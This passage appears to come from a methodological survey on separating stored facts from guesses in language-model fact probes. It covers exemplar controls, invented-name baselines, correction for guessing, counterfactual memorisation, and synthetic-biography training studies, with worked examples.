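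Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, found that a one-layer model with a built-in store of facts often needed only eight training sequences to learn in-context factual recall. They also note that the task is easier when each relation has its own set of answers, because the exemplars' answers then rule out the other relations. Birthplace and workplace have the same cities as possible answers, so a model has to know the exemplars' facts to tell which relation they illustrate. A model may therefore fail on the test subject because it doesn't know the facts in the exemplars.

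### Controls for exemplars

An exemplar control changes the exemplars or the subject to find out which of these sources of information raises the score. Four are useful for fact probes:

| Control | What it removes | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars balanced over answers | Differences in how often answers occur | Format, type and a leaked answer |
| The same exemplars with shuffled pairings | The link between each subject and its answer | Format, type, frequency and a leaked answer |
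| Exemplars from another relation with the same answer type | The relation, and most information about its common answers | Format and type |
| The same exemplars before an invented subject | Stored facts about the test subject | Everything the exemplars convey |

*Balanced exemplars* work best when each possible answer appears equally often, because leaving one out makes the others more prominent. With dozens of possible answers, an experimenter may need a long prompt or several sets of exemplars.

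*Shuffled pairings* test whether the model uses the exemplars to identify the relation. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of labels, the kind of input and the format mattered more. The incorrect birth years in Wu and colleagues' prompt did lower the probability of correct answers, probably because nothing else in the prompt identified the relation. If accuracy on a fact probe survives shuffling, the wording already identifies the relation or the model is using some other cue. Shuffling is a weak control when one answer is very common. If 60% of the answers are French, more than a third of the shuffled pairs will still be correct by chance.

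Exemplars from another relation show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from revealing the type of answer expected. To test birthplaces, for example, the experimenter could use exemplars that pair companies with the cities of their headquarters. If these raise accuracy as much as birthplace exemplars do, the gain came from showing the model that it should name a city. Ranking the correct answer within a list of candidates, as Dufter and colleagues did, also removes the advantage of knowing the type. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses both random and hard candidates to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues.

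Each of these comparisons also needs a score without exemplars, because even correct exemplars can lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested models trained to follow instructions on sentiment, logic and mathematics. In the sentiment test, they replaced some exemplars with equally correct ones containing negations, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Accuracy fell, in some cases below the score without exemplars. They did not test facts, but for models trained to follow instructions, an instruction to answer with one city could specify the format and type of answer without naming any city.

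The most direct way to estimate the guess rate is to replace each subject with an invented name, keep everything else the same, and score the answers against the original subjects' reference answers. Suppose a model scores 30% on a relation without exemplars and 45% with ten, and that with invented names it scores 3% and 20%. After correcting for guessing, the estimated share of facts the model knows is k = 0.27 / 0.97, or 28%, without exemplars and k = 0.25 / 0.80, or 31%, with them. Only about 3 points of the 15-point gain in accuracy would then be evidence that the exemplars brought out more stored facts.

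## Invented and matched names as a baseline

Experimenters can also use the invented names that serve as a control for exemplars to estimate the guess rate of any fact probe. In this method, called the random-entity baseline, they ask the model the same question about invented subjects. The model cannot have learned about these subjects, so its answers are a sample of its guesses. For example, to see whether a model could have guessed Jean Marais's native language, an experimenter can ask for the native languages of 20 invented people with similar names and count how often the model answers French.

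A prompt-only query also samples guesses, but it hides the subject's name and any cues the name provides. Each wording therefore gives one distribution of answers, the same for Marais as for Ceccaldi. An invented name still provides cues, so the distribution can change with the style of the name. The two baselines differ greatly for questions such as nationality, which GPT-4.1-mini could usually infer from a name.

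For person i, whose reference answer is o_i, the guess rate is

g_i = (1/m) Σ_j 1[ô(n_ij) = o_i]

Here n_i1 to n_im are m invented names that match the person's name, and ô(n) is the model's answer for the name n. Invented people have no native language, so the experimenter scores the model's answers for them against the real person's native language. The guess rate g is the average of g_i over all the real people in the test.

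### Control names that share part of a real name

An invented name can match a real one in several ways, and each leaves different cues in place. *When the Text Is Silent*, an audit from November 2026, compared 995 public figures with 3,906 control names of four kinds. The figures came from the most viewed biographies on the English Wikipedia. The example names below show what each kind could look like for Marais:

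| Control name | Example | What it shares with the real name |
|---|---|---|
| Same first name | Jean Fontenel | The first name, and a surname of similar origin |
| Same surname | Luc Marais | The surname, and a first name of similar origin |
| Near miss | Jean Marait | All but one letter |
| Synthetic | Luc Fontenel | Only region and gender |

Suppose a model says that Jean Marais spoke French. If it gives the same answer for an invented name, Luc Fontenel, any French-sounding name may be enough to produce it. If it answers French for other people called Jean but not for Luc Fontenel, the first name is probably the cue. If it answers French only for Marais, it probably has information about him. Results for people who share his surname are harder to interpret, because the surname can lead the model to answer about a famous relative.

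The audit first asked three models whether they knew of a specific real person with each name, and told them not to guess. For names they did not know, the models could also name a real person whose name was similar. The last column shows how often they linked a near miss to the right public figure:

| Model | Public figure | Same first name | Same surname | Synthetic name | Near miss linked to the figure |
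|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 19.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 14.5% | 79.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know a real person behind a fifth of the synthetic names. Some of these claims may be true, because the researchers rejected a control name only if it belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry linked to at least ten pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so names of lesser-known people could remain. Sharing half of a celebrity's name did not make a claim more likely. All three models claimed to know the synthetic names slightly more often than the names that shared half of a celebrity's name.

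The question invited the models to point out a resemblance, so the near-miss figures do not show that the models confused the two people. A model can report that "Jean Marait" resembles Jean Marais without treating them as the same man.

### Famous names in a text that says nothing about them

The audit's main experiment tests text annotation, not factual recall. Each model read a short text about a person and chose labels for their occupation, country, age bracket and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. Some texts gave no relevant information, such as one about a person who had recently joined a community choir. The right label was then "cannot determine", even if the model knew facts about someone with that name.

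With these texts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for the synthetic one. The difference was 14.9 points for age bracket and 6.8 for country. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment after reading only that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. The model never gave the remembered labels for synthetic names or for names that shared only a first name or surname, and it gave them about 1% of the time for near misses. When it gave a specific label for a famous name, the label was correct in 354 of 359 cases.

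The 17.0-point contrast measures how often the model used stored facts when the instructions told it to rely on the text, not how many occupations it had stored. Asked directly, it gave the right occupation for 91.3% of the figures it recognised. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a contrast of exactly zero, yet they knew the occupations of about 92% of the figures they recognised. A fact probe that lets a model decline could hide stored facts in the same way.

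The option to decline also explains why the synthetic names scored zero. If the models had been forced to name an occupation, they would sometimes have matched the real figure's by luck. More than half of the 995 figures worked in film, television or music, so a model that answered "entertainment" for every name might often be right.

The design would still suit a fact probe if a direct question replaced the silent text. Each figure and its control names appear in identical texts and are scored against the same answers, so a consistent difference must come from the names. The separate recognition test also helps check whether the contrast depends on recognising the figure. GPT-5.6 Luna's contrast for occupation was 17.2 points among the 947 figures it recognised and zero among those it did not, although there were only 14 of these. The researchers chose their main comparisons using 300 of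 the figures and then tested them on the other 695, where the contrast for occupation was 16.3 points. This guards against picking control names or comparisons that happen to give the largest difference.

When labeling gender, all three models often inferred it from the name despite the instructions, whether the name was famous or synthetic. GPT-5.6 Luna declined to give a gender about equally often for both kinds of name. The main contrast excludes gender because a famous name and a control with the same first name give the same cue about gender.

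### When invented names do as well as real ones

To check whether Gemini 3.0 Flash remembered real voters, Dasanaike tested it on synthetic names, which recombine real first names and surnames within each racial group. These names amount to a random-entity baseline for race. The model classified them at least as accurately as the names of real voters, so its accuracy on real voters is not evidence that it had memorized anyone's race.

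Dasanaike also used real people as a baseline. Voters who first registered in North Carolina in 2025 could not have appeared in any voter files in the model's training data, but those who registered by 2010 could have. The model classified 81.8% of the recent registrants correctly and 84.5% of the earlier ones, a difference within sampling error for groups with 100 voters from each racial category. Using real names avoids having to invent realistic people, but the recent registrants could still have appeared in other training text, such as a local news story.

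### From two accuracies to an estimate

Suppose an experimenter asks a model for the native languages of 1,000 real people and it gets 840 right. The experimenter then invents 20 matched names for each person and asks the same question about them. For 600 of the people, the name fits the language, as it does for Marais. For the other 400 it does not, as with Ceccaldi. The results are as follows:

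| | Correct for real people | Same answer for invented people | Difference | Estimated share stored, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name fits the language (600) | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 60% |
| Name does not fit (400) | 66% | 15% | 51 points | 60% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 84% | 60% | 24 points | 60% |

The 24-point difference estimates the share of questions that the model answered correctly only because it had information about the person. The correction for guessing adds the stored facts that the model would have guessed correctly anyway, which gives k = 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%.

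Of the 240 additional correct answers, 204 are about people whose names do not fit their language. For people whose names do fit, the estimate of k depends on a difference of only 6 points. If the model had answered correctly for 93% of the invented names in that group instead of 90%, k would have fallen from 60% to 43%. Matching names to each person therefore matters most when the names reveal the most about the answer.

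Twenty invented names per person are enough to estimate the overall average guess rate, but they give only a rough estimate for any one person. If the true guess rate for a name is 60%, an estimate from 20 invented names has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Scoring invented people against the right answer

Some studies give invented subjects invented answers too, and their baselines then mean something different. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, took a network of connected facts from Wikidata and renamed its people, places and organisations consistently. Toronto became Metrovale, for instance, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They asked models questions that require several facts, such as who gave their name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The "knowledge advantage gap" is

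KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is the score with real names and P_S the score with invented ones. Without any documents to consult, the models had an F1 score of about 20 on the real questions and near zero on the renamed ones.

The renaming also changed the answers, so George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. A model might guess Vancouver from Reynolds's nationality, but it could not guess the invented name. The gap of about 20 points therefore includes any correct guesses on the real questions. This suits Gu and colleagues, who wanted to separate all prior knowledge of the names from reasoning over documents. A fact probe needs to score responses about the invented subject against the real answer.

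A similar problem affects the baseline in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026). Li and Shi asked 36 models about thousands of people, tools and papers, and another model judged whether each response contained a specific, correct fact that was hard to guess. To measure how often guesses passed this test, they also asked about invented subjects. The recognition rate was about 1% for 41 invented people and artifacts, such as software tools, and 6% for four invented papers, whose descriptive titles hinted at their content. Li and Shi subtract the 6% when they compare groups of papers.

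These low rates show that the judge rarely credits fabrications. They may understate how often guesses about real people are marked correct, because a guess can happen to be true of a real researcher. A model that answered "has published at a leading machine learning conference" would be right about many computer scientists. Scoring the responses about invented researchers against the records of matched real ones would test how often the judge credits such guesses.

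### Models that decline unfamiliar names

A random-entity baseline assumes that a model guesses about an invented person as it would about a real person whose details it has not stored. If the model recognises that a name is unfamiliar and declines to answer, the baseline can be too low.

Suppose the model in the example with 1,000 people answers for only 20% of the invented names, and 60% of those answers match the real person's language. Counting refusals as wrong gives a guess rate of 12% and raises k from 60% to 82%. Ignoring refusals gives a guess rate of 60% and leaves k at 60%. The 12% rate is right only if the model would decline just as often for real people whose language it has not stored. A familiar name might make it more likely to guess.

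Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, asked 13 models about things that do not exist and counted how often the responses treated them as real. The average rate was 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, 42.3% for GPT-4o and 86.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of invented species and medicines as real, but only 18.7% of invented businesses, events and products. Gemma models declined to discuss medicines whether or not they existed, so their refusals on medicines do not show whether they know the name.

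The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used more than 60,000 invented terms and names to measure how often models respond to questions without declining. On a subset of invented names, mostly of events, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, did so for 4.7% of questions about whether the thing existed and 80.4% of questions about where it was or took place. A model may therefore deny knowing a name in a recognition test and still guess when a fact probe takes the person's existence for granted, so the refusal rate and the accuracy have to come from the same question.

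Larger models did not always decline to answer more often. Llama 3 70B answered 36.2% of the questions about places, compared with 3.7% for Llama 3 8B. A baseline measured on a small model can't be used for a larger model from the same family.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented subjects with real ones, across eight models, two kinds of subject and four kinds of question. Refusal rates for invented subjects correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real subjects and at 0.322 with those for common ones. This suggests invented names are a better stand-in for obscure people than for famous ones, although some of the correlation probably comes from models that refuse often whatever the subject.

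Experimenters can avoid refusals by having the model choose from a list of answers, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, provided they do the same for the real people. A model can still infer the answer from other facts about a famous person, such as the films Marais acted in, but it has no such facts about an invented actor. The difference between its results for real and invented people therefore measures what it knows about the particular person, which may not include the fact in question.

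### Names that turn out to be real

An invented name is useful only if the model has no information about anything with that name. Jung and Gonen built names from parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They searched for each name in four capitalisations, but could have missed names coined after the collection's 2023 cutoff. They also left out people when drawing names from PopQA, one of their question sets, so their results may not fully apply to personal names.

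Bang and colleagues invented species and medicine names by swapping words between real ones, then checked the results against databases. For businesses, events and products, they used language models to generate names, then searched the web for them. Models often recognised their own suggestions as invented, so the researchers used two models to propose names and a third to combine them. For the same reason, letting the model under test invent its own control names could produce an unusually high refusal rate.

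*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names letter by letter, based on which letters tend to follow one another in real names. It then checks place names against GeoNames, a geographical database, and runs web searches, but acknowledges that no one can guarantee a name is absent from training data that outsiders cannot inspect. Experimenters can be sure only when they control the training data, as in the studies of invented people in the next section.

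Strict rules against real names can also remove the cues that the baseline should preserve. *MemoReason* (2026) bars ordinary first names and surnames, even in new combinations, as well as small changes to famous names. These rules suit its purpose of testing reasoning over fictional documents, where unfamiliar names are an advantage. For a question about native language, however, they would exclude Jean Fontenel, and an invented name with no French parts would make the baseline underestimate how often a model can guess the answer from the name.

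A name used in a fact probe can usually belong to a real but unknown private person, because the model only needs to lack information about that person. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), ChatGPT replaced the subject of each question with a plausible name of the right kind, such as a Japanese name for an anime creator, and the researchers checked by hand that the subject did not exist. Saynova and colleagues also generate German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names for their method of sorting single answers, which a later section explains.

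### Differences in spelling and tokens

An invented name may split into more tokens than a real one. "Jean" is common enough to be a single token in many models, whereas an unusual invented name may become several short pieces. A model could then answer differently because of how the name is tokenized, not because it lacks information about the person. Changing one letter of a real name doesn't avoid this problem, since the new spelling can also split differently.

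Dasanaike invented names by recombining real first names and surnames, so each part is still an ordinary name. The experimenter can also choose invented names with the same number of tokens as the real ones, and build a second baseline by another method, such as generating names letter by letter. If the two baselines give similar guess rates, the way of inventing names probably matters little.

*NAMESAKES* (2026) ran checks of this kind on models that generate images from text, using slightly altered names as stand-ins for people whose faces a model has not memorised. It compared these with 100 names made by shuffling real first names and surnames, and tested whether its scores could tell the least famous tenth of the real names from the altered ones. The AUROC was 0.41–0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so the altered names behaved much like the names of obscure real people, at least for image models.

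## Changing the training data to see whether the answer changes

Hiding a subject or inventing a name only approximates a model that lacks a fact. An experimenter who controls the training text can make such a model by removing the fact, then compare it with a model trained on the same text with the fact included. Suppose that over many training runs, models trained on text saying that Jean Marais spoke French answer "French" 95% of the time, and models trained without that fact do so 80% of the time. The guess rate is then 80%, and including the fact added 15 percentage points. The models trained without the fact have still been trained on text about other people called Jean, so their guesses draw on every cue in the question, including cues nobody thought to control for.

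### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. The counterfactual memorisation of a training document x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the training documents, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's performance on the document x, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. E is the average over random subsets and over the randomness of training. The subtracted term is a guess rate because it measures how well a model does on a document it was not trained on.

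Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. For any one document, about 100 of the 400 models were trained on it and 300 were not. They used many models because two training runs differ by chance, and the random subsets let the same models serve for every document, so no document needed its own pair. This took 1,200 training runs for models of only about 112 million parameters, and repeating it at the size of a current model would be prohibitively expensive. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) keeps the same definition while looking for a more efficient measure.

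A document's score depends heavily on how many others resemble it. An article in capital letters about job discrimination scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. A stock-market article written from a common template scored 0.04. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to filter out common knowledge, such as Paris being a city in France.

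In a fact probe, removing one document can make a stored fact look like a guess if other documents also state it. Suppose ten documents state where someone was born, and each model is trained on each document with probability 25%. Training on one of them is enough to store the fact, and a model that hasn't stored it guesses correctly 5% of the time. A model that wasn't trained on one particular document was still trained on at least one of the other nine with probability 1 − 0.75⁹, or 92.5%. It answers correctly about 93% of the time, so removing the document lowers accuracy by only 7 points, although nearly all the correct answers come from a stored fact.

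To measure knowledge of the fact, the experimenter would have to remove every document that states it, in any wording, and then ask a question instead of testing the documents' own text. Zhang and colleagues' "counterfactual influence" is the same difference, but with performance measured on some other text x′. A training article about a recall of turkey meat had a memorisation score of 0.21, but its influence on another website's report of the recall was only 0.04, so training on one report helped little in predicting the other. The models may still have learned about the recall, since most of the words in a news report are not facts about the event.

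### Estimating the effect from the training text

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, avoided retraining by using counts from the text that BERT had read. They considered three shortcuts that a model might take with a LAMA question:

- **Exact match:** it repeats the answer from a sentence that it has read word for word.
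- **Pattern–object co-occurrence:** it gives the answer that appears most often with the question's wording, whoever the subject is.
- **Subject–object co-occurrence:** it gives the answer that appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the question asks.

To study the last shortcut, Elazar and colleagues compared how often the model predicted the object that appears most often with each subject and how often it predicted the second most frequent one. A raw comparison would mislead, because other factors affect both the counts and the predictions. To decide which factors to hold constant, they drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. In their graph, facts about the world determine which subjects and objects appear together. These pairs and the available wordings produce the sentences in the training data. The trained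 model and the question then produce the answer.

For subject–object co-occurrence, the graph implies that it is enough to hold constant how many sentences the pair shares. The estimate is

P(Ŷ | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Ŷ | X, C = c) P(C = c)

Here Ŷ is whether the model predicts the object, X is whether the object is the subject's most frequent partner, and C is which of five ranges the number of shared sentences falls into. do(X) means that the formula estimates what would happen if someone set X rather than just observing it.

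In an invented example of the adjustment, among pairs that share many sentences, a model predicts the most frequent partner 50% of the time and the runner-up 20% of the time. Among pairs that share few, it predicts them 15% and 5% of the time. If 40% of the most frequent partners and 10% of the runners-up share many sentences with their subject, the raw difference is 29% − 6.5% = 22.5 points. A quarter of all pairs share many sentences, so the adjusted effect is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 points.

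Elazar and colleagues also wrote "anti-patterns", which ask for the same type of answer but express a different relation. A model that uses the relation should complete "Safari is a product of ____" and "Safari was sold to ____" differently. A model that relies on co-occurrence would answer Apple both times. These are the estimated effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
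|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERT-base models | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

Networks with random parameters had effects between −3.5 and 3.6 points, so the larger effects probably come from training. RoBERTa learned from the same text as BERT but relied much less on subject–object co-occurrence, so corpus counts alone do not determine which shortcut a model uses.

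The effects also differ greatly between relations. Across the 25 BERT models, the subject–object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for *capital of*, but 1.9 for place of birth and almost zero for occupation. The pattern–object effect was about 50 points for music genre, the relation in which most of LAMA's answers are "jazz".

These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions, which nobody can test from the data. Product names may be one such factor. A product named after its maker probably appears in many sentences with the maker's name, and a model can also copy that name from the question, so part of the 57.7-point effect for manufacturers may come from copying. Elazar and colleagues leave to future work a sensitivity analysis, which would show how strong an unmeasured factor must be to change the result.

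A large subject–object effect also does not show that a model lacks the fact. In one of their examples, the model answered "France" both for "Paris, the capital of ____" and for "Paris is not the capital of ____". It ignored the negation, but may still have stored that Paris is the capital of France. The exact-match effect compares two wordings of one fact, only one of which appeared in the training text. Its small size suggests that BERT rarely needs the exact sentence, but is weak evidence about whether BERT has stored the fact.

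Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, left the training data unchanged. They hid words in Wikipedia sentences that state a fact and measured how far the reciprocal rank of the correct answer fell. In a sentence about Columbus, for instance, the model had to restore the date of his death. For BERT-large, hiding the words closest to the answer lowered the reciprocal rank by 0.41. Hiding the words that co-occur most strongly with the answer lowered it by 0.18, and hiding the words that determine the fact ("Columbus" and "died") lowered it by 0.16. Hiding random words lowered it by 0.10. The order was the same for all eight models in the study.

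A model can therefore complete a sentence from its own training text without relying much on the subject. But the comparison probably understates the subject's importance, because the rest of the sentence still describes an Italian explorer born in 1451. Hiding the neighbouring words may also remove the clue that the answer is a date. The study's second half is more useful for fact probes. The more a model relied on the words that determine a fact, the better it tended to answer separate questions about that fact, while it tended to answer worse when it relied on neighbouring words.

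### Invented people with random attributes

Experimenters who write the training text can remove cues that help a model guess, instead of adjusting for them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small models on them from scratch. Each person had a unique name and a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer drawn at random, independently of the name and of one another, so the name Anya Briar Forger gives no hint of where she studied. A finished model asked about invented people can only guess, but these models were trained on the biographies, so they can answer correctly.

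Every value of an attribute is equally likely, so the guess rate follows from the number of values:

| Attribute | Possible values | Guess rate | Loss when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.0015% | 11.12 |
| University | 300 | 0.33% | 5.70 |
| Employer | 263 | 0.38% | 5.57 |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.50% | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 1.00% | 4.61 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that knows only that the 300 universities are equally common gives each a probability of 1/300, so its loss is ln 300, or about 5.70. If it gave the correct university a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. A guess is right only 1 time in 300, so correcting for guessing changes little, and a model that names the right university for 50% of people has stored it for an estimated 49.8%.

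The one exception in the dataset is the city where a person works, which depends on the employer. Since 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, always answering "New York" is right about 13.7% of the time. A model could also work out the city from the employer without having stored it separately.

When a model is unlikely to guess the right answer, a correct answer is good evidence that it knows the fact, but a wrong answer may mean either that it never stored the fact or that it couldn't retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with its sentences in a fixed order, the models completed the biographies with more than 99% accuracy but answered almost no questions correctly about the other half. Accuracy improved greatly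 when the training text described each person in several ways. The models trained on single biographies had stored the facts, but in a form they could not use to answer questions.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to check whether a model had really forgotten. After learning about 100,000 people, the model answered nearly all questions about them correctly. Within 150 steps of training on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10%. Brief retraining on questions about half of the original people restored nearly 100% accuracy on the other half. Nobody can infer one invented person's university from another's, so the model must have kept the facts about the other half. The same result would be less convincing with LAMA's relations, because the model could learn patterns from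 the retraining facts, as tuned prompts do.

### Learning the answers before the people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used synthetic biographies to follow a model through training. Their default model had 44 million parameters and read biographies of about 64,000 people, encountering each person about 32 times on average. For each person, they held out five of the 25 wordings of every attribute for testing, so the model could not pass the test by repeating a sentence it had read about that person.

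The no-knowledge baseline is the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. This loss is the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ_o P(o) ln P(o), which equals the logarithm of the number of answers when all are equally likely. With 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and random birth dates, the baseline averages about 6.8 over the six attributes.

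Training went through three phases. In a brief first phase, the model learned which answers were possible and how common they were, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss then stayed there, with accuracy near zero, until the third phase, when the model began to link individuals to their attributes. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. One explanation is that a model has to see the same person several times before it can link the attributes to that person.

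The plateau also has a cause inside the network, in the model's attention. Early in training, the model attended more to the words that indicate the type of attribute than to the person's name, and attention to the name increased during the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a model that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. A model on the plateau is thus a real example of a model that can identify what is being asked but has no information about the subject.

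After the plateau, the baseline no longer describes how the model guesses. Zucchet and colleagues tested 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. Soon after the model began storing facts about the others, its loss on these people rose above the baseline because it was giving confident wrong answers. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on one randomly chosen university and spreads the rest evenly. Its accuracy is still 0.33%, but its average loss is about 8.0 instead of 5.70. If it has stored 29% of the facts perfectly and guesses this way on the rest, its overall loss is 5.70, which is the baseline. A loss below the baseline therefore shows that the model has stored something about individuals, but a model at the baseline may have done so too. Accuracy would reveal the stored facts in this example, because it would be about 29%.

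### What carries over to natural text

Zucchet and colleagues speculate that models trained on natural text also have plateaus when they must develop a new internal mechanism for a task. The guess rates certainly do not carry over to natural text, because real answers are unevenly distributed and related to people's names. Suppose half of the people in a text speak French and half Italian, and 80% have names that fit their language. A model that knows only the even split has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that also uses the names, but knows nothing else about the people, has a loss of 0.50. Compared with 0.69, this loss would seem to show that the model had learned about individuals. The right baseline is the uncertainty that remains once the name is known, which nobody knows exactly for real names.

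Leaving some people out of the training data solves this problem without any calculation, since a model can apply a rule about names to them too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with web text, training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each size they trained a standard model and another whose training text also contained inserted biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the insertions to keep the counts accurate.

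The names in Hubble's biographies depend on nationality, so a model can guess some answers from a name. Wei and colleagues generated some biographies the same way but left them out of the training data. A model's accuracy on these measures how often it guesses correctly, including from names. With 16 copies of a biography in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller text identified missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt gave the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name, as a fact probe does. The same number of copies also had less effect in the larger training text, so no fixed number of copies is enough to store a fact.

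The Hubble models trained on some questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, also improved slightly on PopQA questions that were not in their training data. Comparing these models with the standard models would count this improvement as memory of the inserted questions. Comparing questions inserted many times with questions inserted zero times, within the same model, avoids this error.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, traced answers to training text without inserting anything. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training corpus is public. Another language model wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in that corpus, and Ye and colleagues compared the results with questions about events after the models' release:

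| Model | Questions from web text in the corpus | Questions about later events | Estimated share stored, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 70.1% | 32.9% | 55% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 80.2% | 43.8% | 65% |

The last column corrects for guessing, using each model's accuracy on later events as its guess rate. The larger model also did better on events it could not have seen in training, so using one guess rate for both models would exaggerate how many more facts it had stored.

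These estimates are probably too high. Ye and colleagues discarded every question about later events that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly at least once in 11 open-ended attempts, to exclude questions the models could answer from older text. As they acknowledge, this also removed questions that are easy to guess, so the guess rate is too low. The two sets also differ in subject matter, and so perhaps in difficulty. Counterfactual memorisation avoids both problems by comparing how models trained on a text and models not trained on it perform on that text. For OLMo 2, that would mean deleting the relevant passages from the public corpus and retraining the models.

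## Sorting single answers into recall, heuristic and guess

A guess rate describes a whole set of questions, so it can't be used to tell which of the correct answers were guesses. In the earlier example, a model scores 70 out of 100 on a relation whose most common answer is right for 60 subjects. Correcting for guessing gives 25 correct answers from stored facts and 45 from luck. If the model gives the most common answer whenever it lacks a fact, and its stored facts are typical of the relation, the 10 correct answers that name something rarer all come from stored facts. The other 60 correct answers are identical, so the score can't be used to tell which 15 of them come from stored facts.

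Researchers who study how a network retrieves facts examine its internal states one question at a time, so they need to know which answers were retrieved and which were guessed. If they select every question the model got right, their sample will mix the two. Saynova and colleagues therefore look for signs that a particular answer was a guess, and Calderon and colleagues look for signs that a particular fact is stored.

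### Three checks on one answer

Saynova and colleagues call their method PRISM. They check three things about each answer:

1. Its type is valid. After "was born in", a place name passes and "the" does not.
2. It is stable. The researchers ask for the same fact in at least five wordings, and the answer must be among the model's top three in at least five of them. They treat an answer that appears for only one wording as a guess.
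3. No cue explains it, and the model has probably stored the fact.

For the last check, they look for cues with the string and name filters, plus a wording filter. The wording filter replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and flags the answer if it is still among the model's ten most probable words. To judge whether the model has stored a fact, they use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019, since models store more facts about popular subjects. They treat facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 views as unlikely to be stored. They also ask about invented subjects, as in a random-entity baseline.

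These checks produce four categories. The examples are from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019:

| Category | Prompt | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Benjamin later joined a number of | other | The sentence does not ask for a fact |
| Guess | Joseph Clay was originally from | Ohio | Appears for one wording; 273 page views |
| Heuristic | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | Appears for six wordings; invented person; name filter matches |
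| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Appears for seven wordings; 1,418 page views; no filter matches; correct |

Ohio is a valid type of answer, but GPT-2 XL gave it for only one wording, and the reference answer is Philadelphia. The answer Ukraine stays the same across wordings, so the second check would not identify it as a guess, but the model must have relied on a cue because Serok Nuvrome does not exist. The answer Singapore passes every check.

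The Singapore example is still open to doubt because Ong is a common surname in Singapore, and the filter checked only where the full name is common. The exact-recall category also includes the answer that the music style Shibuya-kei was created in Japan. Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, but the name filter covers only people.

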